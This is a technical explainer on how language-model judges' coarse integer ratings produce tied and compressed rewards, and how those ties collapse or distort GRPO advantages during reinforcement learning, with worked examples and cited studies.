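# Coarse ratings from language-model judges and the tied rewards they produce in reinforcement learning

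## How a judge's rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model once it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, each answer gets a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running code against tests. No program can check whether advice is sound or a short story is good, so for tasks like these developers often use a second language model, the judge, to read and rate each answer.

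In the simplest setup, the judge rates each answer with a whole number, on a scale such as 1–5 or 1–10, and that number is the reward. Judges tend to use only a few of the available values, and different answers to the same prompt often get the same rating, or ratings one point apart for no good reason. This is a problem because widely used training algorithms learn from the differences between those ratings, though how much it matters depends on the details of the training loop.

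### One training step

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) describes a fairly typical version of the loop. The model being trained, called the policy, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied user requests. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and these form a group. The answers differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities.

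A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, acts as the judge. Its instructions contain the user's prompt, one of the eight answers, a list of requirements such as safety and factual accuracy, and a list of qualities such as helpfulness, logic and conciseness. The judge must weigh the qualities together to rate the answer from 1 to 10, and give the lowest rating to any answer that breaks a requirement. Its reply must open with a small block of structured text containing only the rating. A short program, the parser, reads the integer from that block and passes it on as the reward. The reply is limited to 64 tokens, so the judge does no long reasoning beforehand. Other set-ups have the judge reason first, as in the sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which requests a step-by-step analysis followed by a score from 1 to 10.

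Patel and colleagues' prompt lists ten considerations, but the judge returns a single number. This is a holistic rating, and an 8 doesn't show how the judge traded clarity against tone. The alternative is a checklist. In the scheme that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, the judge gives a separate true-or-false verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A checklist can produce many different totals even though each verdict has only two values, but it requires a verdict on every criterion rather than one judgment per answer.

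The judge also rates each answer without seeing the other seven, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Training runs favour pointwise judging largely because it takes less computation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for most of its experiments for this reason. Eight answers need eight ratings, but they form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

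### From reward to advantage

A rating of 8 means little on its own, because it may be the worst rating in the group on an easy prompt and the best on a hard one. The algorithm therefore converts each reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with the average reward the policy receives and derives how to change the policy to raise it. The basic method, a 1992 algorithm named REINFORCE, samples some answers and increases the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Ratings from 1 to 10 are all positive, so training pushes up every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and good answers gain only because they are pushed harder. This is wasteful, and with few samples the result is very noisy.

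Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy normally earns on that prompt, from the reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the standard proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if it does not depend on the particular answer. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so changing every answer's reward by the same amount has no effect on the average update. Subtracting a baseline can also make the update much less noisy.

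An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict future reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One reason was expense, since the value model is typically about as large as the policy. The other was that the reward usually arrives only at the last token of an answer, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token before it. GRPO lets the group do the work instead. The average reward of several answers to the same prompt is itself an estimate of what the policy normally earns there. The advantage of answer *i* is

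**A_i = (r_i − mean) / std**

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. (The mean includes the answer's own reward. Before the division, this shrinks the average update by one-eighth in a group of eight, but does not change its direction.)

Suppose the judge rates eight answers 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.12. The answer rated 10 gets an advantage of +1.79, the 9 gets +0.89, the 7 gets −0.89 and the 6 gets −1.79. The four answers rated 8 get zero because their rating equals the mean. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as Mishra and colleagues point out, so GRPO can reinforce some answers only by penalizing others.

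The step ends by updating the policy. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive sentence or to filler. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule keeps the change small. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, there is no further gain from raising a token's probability by more than 30 percent, or lowering it by more than 20 percent, from its value when the policy wrote the answer. Some teams add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Patel and colleagues used a very small one, while Liu and colleagues left it out because it did not help. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats. Liu and colleagues ran it for up to 1,200 steps, about 120 hours, and gave judges that reasoned before rating as many machines as the policy.

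GRPO's advantages depend only on the differences between grades within a group. If every grade in the example were five points lower, so that the group read 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the advantages would stay the same. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, regard this as a flaw, because the best answers in a bad group are still encouraged. In one early batch from a run that trained a model to check code, 18 percent of the answers were failures with a positive advantage. The same property is partly useful with a holistic judge. A judge that rates every answer one point too high does no harm, because subtracting the group mean removes the extra point.

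### The probabilities behind a rating

The parser reads a single integer, but the judge, like any language model, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At the position of the rating, these probabilities are spread over several numbers, for example 60 percent on 8 and 40 percent on 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that most systems keep either the most likely token or a single token drawn at random, and discard the other probabilities.

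The modal score is the rating with the highest probability, here 8. The expected score is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, here 7.6. If the judge instead put 60 percent on 8 and 40 percent on 9, the modal score would still be 8, but the expected score would be 8.4. Liu and colleagues, whose judges rate from 0 to 9, used the expected score as the reward because it discriminates better between answers. Drawing one token at random introduces judge noise, so the same answer can get a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next.

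*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the judge first forms a continuous, noisy impression of an answer. Cut points divide the range of impressions into bands, and the rating is the number of the band the impression falls in. This is an assumption about how ratings behave, and nobody has observed such bands inside a judge. Under this model, rounding to whole numbers can hide a difference between answers, because two at opposite ends of a band get the same rating. It can also exaggerate a difference, because two nearly identical answers on either side of a cut point get ratings a full point apart.

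### Ties, narrow ranges and resolution

Two answers to the same prompt tie when they receive the same score, and the tie rate is the share of answer pairs that tie. In a group of answers rated 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10, the four 8s make six tied pairs out of 28, so the tie rate is 21 percent.

A judge's range is compressed when its scores occupy only a small part of the scale, usually near the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models rate pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. On a 1–10 scale, the preferred answers often scored above 8, but some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. The scale alone does not cause this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models rating candidate solutions to research-level maths problems spread their scores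 over much of a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen models clustered theirs near 10.

Compression and ties often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, asked a Gemini model to score 2,046 written descriptions of simulated moon landings from 0 to 10. The scores covered almost the whole scale, yet 274 descriptions got a 0 and 731 got a 9, and half of the pairs Yu wanted to compare were tied. Conversely, eight scores between 7.6 and 8.4 can all be different, and then the narrow range doesn't weaken GRPO's training signal. Yu notes that GRPO's advantages stay the same when all the scores in a group are shifted by the same amount or stretched by the same factor, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the stretching. The narrow range is harmless only if the small gaps reflect real differences between the answers, because the division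 magnifies noise too.

The property to watch is therefore score resolution, which is how finely a judge's scores separate answers of different quality. It depends on the values the judge uses, and the number of points on the scale is a poor guide to it. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measure one part of it by dividing one by the chance that two answers picked at random get the same score. This gives the number of equally used values that the judge's scores are equivalent to. For example, a judge that used ten values equally often would give two random answers the same score one time in ten, so its result would be ten. Three judges with a 0–100 scale, which has 101 values, came out at between seven and ten. A high result is necessary but not sufficient for good resolution, since a judge that gave random scores would also get one. The random pairs also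 mix answers to different prompts. The answers in a GRPO group all respond to one prompt and come from one policy, so they tend to be more alike, and matching scores may well be more common.

### Eight answers that all look like an 8

A made-up example shows how much information can be lost in the last step, when the judge's probabilities are reduced to a single integer. Eight answers to one prompt have expected scores of 7.6, 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4. The judge splits its probability between 7 and 8 for the answers below 8, and between 8 and 9 for those above 8.

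| Answer | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Expected score | Modal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 7.6 | 8 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 7.8 | 8 |
| C | 10% | 90% | 0% | 7.9 | 8 |
| D | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 8 |
| E | 0% | 90% | 10% | 8.1 | 8 |
| F | 0% | 80% | 20% | 8.2 | 8 |
| G | 0% | 70% | 30% | 8.3 | 8 |
| H | 0% | 60% | 40% | 8.4 | 8 |

The expected scores span less than one point of the scale, but no two tie, so they rank all the answers in order from A to H. Whether that order is right depends on how good the judge is. A parser that takes the modal score, the most likely rating, gives all eight answers an 8, so all 28 pairs tie and every advantage in the group is zero. If the system samples each rating instead, a few 7s and 9s will probably appear, but which answers get them is partly luck. Answer H has the highest expected score, but it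 would still get an 8 more often than a 9.

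## Why ratings cluster on a few values

In the made-up example above, eight answers tied because the parser kept only one integer per answer and discarded the judge's probabilities. Real judges also give tied ratings often, and discarded probabilities are only one possible reason. An answer may be hard to rate without another to compare it with, the judge may tend to give certain numbers regardless of the answer, or the answers may be about equally good. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a longer scale, for example, doesn't help when the answers are equally good.

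### How often judges tie

Girrbach and colleagues measured ties on pairs of answers in which one should have scored higher. They drew 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference mixture, a training set of 273,000 prompts. Each prompt comes with a chosen answer, which GPT-4 preferred, and a rejected answer. Twelve judge models rated every answer separately, including three trained specifically for judging (Prometheus and two sizes of Selene). Each judge wrote feedback and then gave a whole number, following a short description of what each rating means. Each judge rated each answer ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and the repeated ratings often disagreed.

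On the ten-point version of the prompt, most ratings fell between 7 and 9, and even the rejected answers scored well. On the 1–5 version, Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 in two ways. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer got the higher rating. Lenient agreement also counts ties as correct, so the tie rate is lenient minus strict agreement. It is 92.6 − 50.1 = 42.5 percent for Llama3 70B and 85.9 − 16.9 = 69 percent for InternLM2.5 20B.

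| Judge | Strict agreement | Lenient agreement | Tie rate | Correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 87% |
| Llama3 8B | 32.5% | 75.3% | 42.8% | 57% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 93.8% | 43.8% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.9% | 88.0% | 47.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% | 88.5% | 51.4% | 76% |
| GLM4 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 74% |
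| ExaOne3.5 32B | 29.1% | 86.2% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Selene 8B | 23.3% | 82.2% | 58.9% | 57% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 20.6% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 91.6% | 62.2% | 78% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 55% |

The average tie rate is 53 percent. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered as GPT-4 did. A low tie rate does not ensure that a judge agrees with GPT-4 on those pairs. The two Llama models tie almost equally often, but the larger one agrees with GPT-4 on 87 percent of its untied pairs, while the smaller one does little better than chance.

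Other studies found similar clustering with quite different judges and tasks. In *G-EVAL*, an early example, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries and chatbot replies. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale. The models also usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. Liu and colleagues therefore used expected scores instead.

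Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, asked Llama3-70B to score how well an answer followed one safety rule, using a scale from 0 to 1. In most cases the model returned 0, 0.5 or 1. These were not holistic ratings, but they show that a judge can rely mostly on a few values even when the scale allows many more.

Ties also occur when one answer works and the other fails. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge records of AI agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. With integer scores, 27 percent of comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt at the same task ended in a tie.

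Ratings sometimes cluster below the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both extremes and favoured the middle. In the essay-marking tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 36.3 percent of the reference marks were at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, but five of the judges put at most 9.3 percent of their ratings for any trait there. High ratings for chatbot answers may therefore depend as much on the answers and the prompt as on a general tendency of judges.

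### Measuring resolution from a histogram

A histogram of a judge's ratings is enough to work out how often it ties. Suppose a judge with a ten-point scale gives 70 percent of answers an 8, 20 percent a 7 and 10 percent a 9. If two answers are picked at random, the chance that both have an 8 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that both have a 7 is 0.04, and the chance that both have a 9 is 0.01. The tie rate is the sum of the squared shares:

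**tie rate = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54**

Here p_k is the share of answers that get rating k, and K is the number of ratings on the scale. One divided by the tie rate is the effective number of levels, a measure that Gondara and colleagues applied to scales of different lengths. For this judge it is 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85. The judge uses three of its ten ratings, but its answers tie slightly more often than if they were split evenly between two ratings.

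Gondara and colleagues had three judges rate 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts on a 1–5 scale. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection tied 24 to 30 percent of the time, as often as if the judges had used 3.3 to 4.2 levels equally. These tie rates are much lower than those in the table above, probably because most random pairs come from different prompts. But in 60 to 66 percent of prompts, two or more answers shared the highest rating, even though prompts had fewer than four answers on average.

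A histogram that mixes prompts can therefore be misleading for reinforcement learning. Suppose a judge gives an 8 to every answer to an easy prompt and a 5 to every answer to a hard one. With equally many of each, the combined histogram has two effective levels and a tie rate of 50 percent. But all the answers within each group tie, so the policy learns nothing. Calculating the tie rate for each group and averaging the results is safer.

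In a small group, it is also better to count tied pairs directly than to add up the squared shares of each rating, because squaring counts each answer as tied with itself. The error is negligible with thousands of ratings but not with eight. For the group rated 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10, the squared shares add up to 31 percent, but only 21 percent of pairs are tied.

Rank correlation, the usual measure of a judge's quality, can hide ties. It compares the order of the judge's scores with the order of human or other trusted scores. A common version, Kendall's tau-b, adjusts for ties in a way that can favour coarse scores. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Tau-b is about 0.82, although the judge cannot tell the best answer from the second best. Tau-a, which makes no adjustment, is 0.67. When Liu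 and colleagues replaced probability-weighted scores with plain ones in *G-EVAL*, GPT-4's average Kendall correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They attribute the rise to the extra ties and warn that it does not reflect better judging.

### Lost probabilities

If ties come from reducing the judge's probabilities to one integer, then using those probabilities should break the ties, and in the right direction more often than not. There is good evidence that it breaks them. Wang and colleagues found that the modal score tied more often than any other method they tested. It was also the least accurate of the methods that return discrete scores.

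Kwok and colleagues describe a case that suggests how much information the lost probabilities hold. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed attempt, it never made this check on the real database. Gemini 2.5 Flash noted the difference in its written reasoning, but described it as if one attempt were only slightly cleaner than the other. Over 100 repeated evaluations on a 1–5 scale, the successful attempt received the higher integer score 12 times and tied 88 times.

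The expected scores, calculated from the same probabilities, never tied. They favoured the successful attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. If the 12 correct results stayed correct, the expected score broke 57 of the 88 ties correctly (65 percent, against 50 percent for guessing) and turned the other 31 into errors. The integer rating therefore discarded useful but weak information about this pair. A single pair, picked as an illustration, cannot show how large the effect is in general.

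Discarding the probabilities a judge gives to other ratings cannot fully explain the clustering, because those probabilities are sometimes small. Wang and colleagues found that when a judge reasons in writing before it rates, its probabilities often concentrate on one rating, so the expected score is close to the modal score. The judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study wrote feedback before rating. About half of the pairs tied, even though the ratings were sampled at random instead of being modal scores, which should have broken some ties by chance.

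### No second answer to compare with

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that ratings also cluster because most answers look good on their own. A judge that sees one answer has to compare it with the descriptions in its prompt. In their five-point prompt, a 4 is for an answer that follows the instruction well and is helpful and mostly truthful, but may lack some depth or precision. A 5 is for a flawless answer. Most competent answers fit the description of a 4. In many pairs, both answers fit it even though one is clearly better, so the judge may rate both correctly without showing which is better.

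This is not the only reason, because ties persist when the judge sees both answers. In the scoring prompt that Kwok and colleagues describe, the judge sees both attempts and scores each in the same reply, yet the integer scores tied in 27 percent of comparisons. That is well below the 42 to 69 percent in Girrbach and colleagues' test, so seeing both answers may help. But the two studies also used different judges, prompts and tasks, and the difference between a successful and a failed attempt may be easier to see than the difference between two chatbot answers. A fair test would have one judge rate the same answers separately and together, on the same scale.

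### Favourite numbers

Language models produce some numbers more often than others, even when there is nothing to rate. Ratings could cluster if a judge outputs an 8 simply because 8 is a likely token.

Some of this preference seems to arise late in a model's training. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models rated translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. The instruction-tuned models' ratings were concentrated around 8, with similar histograms for different language pairs, although human ratings were distributed quite differently across those pairs. The base models spread their ratings more widely.

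The size of the effect varied widely. Sato and colleagues measured it with kurtosis, which describes how sharply a distribution peaks. On English–German translations, tuning raised the kurtosis of Gemma's ratings from 0.3 to 128, compared with 1.5 for the human ratings, and Gemma's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Kurtosis rose in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons, mostly with Gemma and Mistral, but in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections. Kurtosis is also an imperfect guide to ties. A judge that gives half of all answers a 2 and the other half an 8 has very low kurtosis but a tie rate of 50 percent.

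A tuned model can cluster its ratings more than its base version and still be the better judge. In 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, the tuned model agreed better with human raters than its base version did. The base models followed instructions poorly, and Sato and colleagues think these models' varied ratings may have been partly random.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested the preference for numbers more directly. They wrote 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the range of a rating scale, and kept the ten that the model found most natural. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each number. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability. None of the five models did:

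- Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers.
- Gemma favoured both the lowest and the highest.
- Qwen and Mistral tended to produce a 1, though their preferences changed when the range was 1–5.

The preferences also changed considerably when the request came after the instructions for a rating task. A model does not seem to have one favourite number across tasks.

Asato and colleagues then corrected for these preferences when the models acted as judges, by lowering the probability of the numbers they overproduced and raising the probability of the others. If favourite numbers distort the ratings, this correction should bring the ratings closer to the reference scores. The table gives the five judges' average rank correlation with the reference scores, multiplied by 100, for the version of the correction that included the task instructions.

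| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 61.7 |
| Coherence of a summary | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Helpfulness of a model's answer | 13.0 | 13.8 |

The largest gain was on sentence similarity, and much of it came from Llama, which rose from 7.5 to 47.0. The other four judges gained about two points on average.

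The helpfulness task is the closest to a holistic rating, and the correction hardly helped there. On its scale of 0 to 4, the most common reference score was 4, but four of the five judges gave most answers a 3. The models had shown little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so a general preference for that number doesn't explain the cluster, and the correction made a 3 even more likely. The wording of the scale is a plausible cause. The prompt reserved a 4 for a perfect and comprehensive answer and described a 3 as successful but open to slight improvement, which is true of almost any good answer.

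### Answers that really are alike

Some ties are correct. In *G-EVAL*, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. The readers' agreement with one another was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If human readers cannot agree on which of two good summaries is better, equal ratings from a judge may be the most accurate result, and forcing the judge to choose could only add noise.

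In reinforcement learning, this is likely to happen often, because the answers in a group come from the same policy and prompt. Sato and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that instruction tuning makes a model's output less varied. Further training should reduce variety more, since it makes highly rated kinds of answer more common and removes the obvious mistakes that set bad answers apart. The argument is reasonable, but these studies of judges did not follow a policy through training, so they do not measure how quickly its answers become alike or how many ties result.

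Similar answers can't explain all of the ties. The twelve judges in Girrbach and colleagues' test rated the same pairs, but their tie rates ranged from 42 to 69 percent, so that difference has to come from the judges. Gondara and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared their judges' 1–5 ratings with an existing set of GPT-4 scores for the same answers. Two or more answers shared the top score in 28 percent of prompts in the GPT-4 scores, against 60 to 66 percent in the judges' ratings. So in at least half of the prompts where a judge had a tie for first place, the GPT-4 scores had a single winner. GPT-4 may be wrong about some of those winners, but the extra ties are unlikely to all be between equally good answers.

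### Leniency is a different problem

High average ratings often come with many ties but do not by themselves cause them. A lenient judge rates answers higher than it should, while a judge with low resolution gives the same rating to answers of different quality. Leniency that adds the same amount to every rating does no harm in GRPO, as the previous section explained. A judge that gives every answer a 5 out of 10 is not lenient, but its ratings are useless for training.

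*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, treats a judge's leniency separately from how it ranks the essays. On ENEM, a set of essays with marks from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Rank correlations with the human marks do not reflect this 219-point spread, because adding a constant to every mark leaves the order unchanged.

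The same audit found signs of a compressed range. The judges' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth, so the gap between the two groups was 278 points smaller in the judges' marks. This might do little harm when marks are fine-grained, since the order of the essays could survive, but on a short scale of whole numbers compression produces ties. Suppose that five answers deserve a 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge halves their distances from 7. The scores become 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8, which round to only three different values.

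Leniency causes ties when ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose six answers deserve a 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale. A judge that adds two points to each can give the first three a 7, 8 and 9, but it has to give the other three a 10, so the ratings no longer distinguish the three best answers. As the policy improves, more of its answers reach this ceiling, so leniency that did no harm early in training can hide many of the differences between answers later.

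## What ties do to the advantage

As a policy improves, a lenient judge may give every answer in a group the top rating, and GRPO then learns nothing from that group. A group with only some tied ratings still trains the policy, but a one-point difference in ratings can produce the same advantages as a nine-point difference.

### When every answer ties

Suppose the judge gives all eight answers an 8. The group mean is 8, so each reward minus the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. To avoid this, training software usually adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation, as in the version of the formula that He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give:

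**A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε) = (8 − 8) / (0 + ε) = 0**

When the judge gives all eight answers in a group the same rating, whether 2 or 9, every advantage is zero. An answer's advantage multiplies its contribution to the update, so the reward has no effect on the policy through this group. He et al. call this advantage collapse and warn that the usual loss and accuracy curves do not reveal it. Some training runs, including Garg and Venkatesh's, skip such groups, but the compute used to generate and rate the answers is still wasted.

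The small constant ε makes little difference unless the scores are exactly equal, in which case every advantage is zero. As He and colleagues show, the squared advantages in a group of G answers add up to G × std² / (std + ε)². If ε is one millionth and the standard deviation is only 0.01, the sum is still 99.98 percent of its maximum. Scores that differ only in the second decimal place therefore produce advantages almost as large as scores that differ by several points.

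### How often a whole group ties

The chance of a complete tie follows from how often the judge gives each rating. If a share p_k of the answers to a prompt get rating k, the chance that all G answers in a group get that rating is p_k multiplied by itself G times. Adding up over the ratings gives:

**chance that the whole group ties = p_1^G + p_2^G + … + p_K^G**

For two answers, this is the tie rate. For larger groups, the most common rating accounts for almost all of the total:

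| Share of answers with the most common rating | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

If a judge gives 70 percent of answers an 8, more than half of all pairs tie, but all the answers in a group of eight get the same score only 6 percent of the time. If the judge gives 90 percent of answers an 8, the whole group ties 43 percent of the time.

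The formula assumes that the ratings are independent. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because the policy samples its answers separately and a pointwise judge rates each one alone. But the shares have to come from that prompt, since a histogram that mixes prompts can also give the wrong tie rate here. If the judge gives an 8 to 50 percent of answers on half of the prompts and to 90 percent on the other half, applying the formula to the combined histogram gives a tie rate of 6 percent, but the true rate is about 22 percent.

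The same thing happens with right-or-wrong rewards, where the formula has only two terms, one for all answers being right and one for all being wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates, and finds that 44 percent of groups of eight would tie. A problem that the model solves half of the time would tie less than 1 percent of the time, so most of the ties come from problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. The 44 percent figure depends on the problems in Big-Math and cannot be used as an estimate for a judge, but any prompt whose answers nearly all get the same rating will also produce many tied groups.

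Ties can also determine which prompts the policy learns from. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analyses runs that also used right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight. The hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When a hard prompt did contribute, dividing by the standard deviation enlarged its advantages about 17 percent more than an easy prompt's, so the hard prompts' main disadvantage was how often their groups tied.

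Larger groups tie less often. He et al. found that the share of tied groups fell from 52 to 20 percent as the group size rose from two to eight, with little further gain beyond six. When a judge assigns the rewards, it must also rate each additional answer.

### When one answer differs

Suppose seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7. The mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each 8 is 0.125 above the mean and gets an advantage of +0.38, while the 7 is 0.875 below it and gets −2.65.

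If the seven answers had got a 10 and the other a 1, the advantages would be the same. In general, when k of the G answers share a higher rating and the rest share a lower one, the advantages are:

**higher rating: +√((G − k) / k)  lower rating: −√(k / (G − k))**

The gap between the two ratings cancels out of both expressions because it multiplies the distance from the mean and the standard deviation alike. The advantages therefore depend only on how many answers received each rating.

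| Group | Advantage of each higher-rated answer | Advantage of each lower-rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 8s, one 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven 10s, one 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Six 8s, two 7s | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Four 8s, four 7s | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One 8, seven 7s | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The tied answers also get the same advantage whatever their quality. In the made-up example from the first section, eight answers labelled A to H had expected scores from 7.6 to 8.4. If the judge's sampled ratings are 7 for A and 8 for the others, training makes B to H more likely by the same amount. Advantages calculated from the expected scores would have been −0.95 for B and +1.45 for H. B, C and D have expected scores below the group's average, so training should have made them less likely.

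A lopsided group, such as one split 7–1, has less influence on the update than an evenly split one. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt is the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between two average directions, one that makes the right answers more likely and one that makes the wrong answers more likely. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, objects that dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes GRPO respond most strongly to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single odd answer, whose advantage is far larger than any in an evenly split group, but not of the group as a whole.

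Their proof also applies to ratings whenever a group contains only two different values, because GRPO then gives the same advantages as it would for right and wrong answers. The multiplier depends only on the split, so it is 0.33 both for seven 8s and one 7 and for seven 10s and one 1. The division narrows the difference between lopsided and even groups. A 7–1 group has 66 percent of the weight of an evenly split group, and would have 44 percent without the division.

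Bay and Yearick also find that when the policy solves a problem only 5 percent of the time, a group of eight gives on average about 54 percent of the update that a very large group would give, because so many groups tie. Reaching 95 percent of that update would take a group of 69. The same figures hold for a prompt on which the judge gives 95 percent of answers an 8 and the rest a 7, so enlarging the group is an inefficient way to deal with a judge that rarely departs from one rating.

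### Compressed scores

A narrow range of scores does not by itself harm GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale. If a group's only two answers score 8.0 and 8.1, they get advantages of −1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 1 and 10.

Compression does its damage when the judge rounds. In the following made-up group, eight answers deserve scores from 3 to 10, but the judge shrinks their distances from 8 to one-fifth:

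| Deserved score | Compressed score | Advantage from either | Rounded rating | Advantage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 | −1.53 | 7 | −1.29 |
| 4 | 7.2 | −1.09 | 7 | −1.29 |
| 5 | 7.4 | −0.65 | 7 | −1.29 |
| 6 | 7.6 | −0.22 | 8 | +0.77 |
| 7 | 7.8 | +0.22 | 8 | +0.77 |
| 8 | 8.0 | +0.65 | 8 | +0.77 |
| 9 | 8.2 | +1.09 | 8 | +0.77 |
| 10 | 8.4 | +1.53 | 8 | +0.77 |

The deserved and compressed scores give identical advantages, although the compressed ones span only 1.4 points. After rounding, the best answer gets the same advantage as one that deserved a 6. The advantages of the answers that deserved a 5 and a 6 now differ by as much as those of any two answers in the group.

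Since the division magnifies noise too, a compressed judge also has to be correspondingly more precise.

### Removing the division

One response to these problems is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in a method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), where the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The rationale is that GRPO gives extra weight to questions with a low standard deviation, which with right-or-wrong rewards are the very easy and very hard ones. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by the length of each answer, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers.

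With this change, the size of a gap matters again. Seven 8s and one 7 give advantages of +0.125 and −0.875, while seven 10s and one 1 give +1.125 and −7.875, nine times as much. This is useful if one-point differences are often accidental, because an accidental 7 has much less influence.

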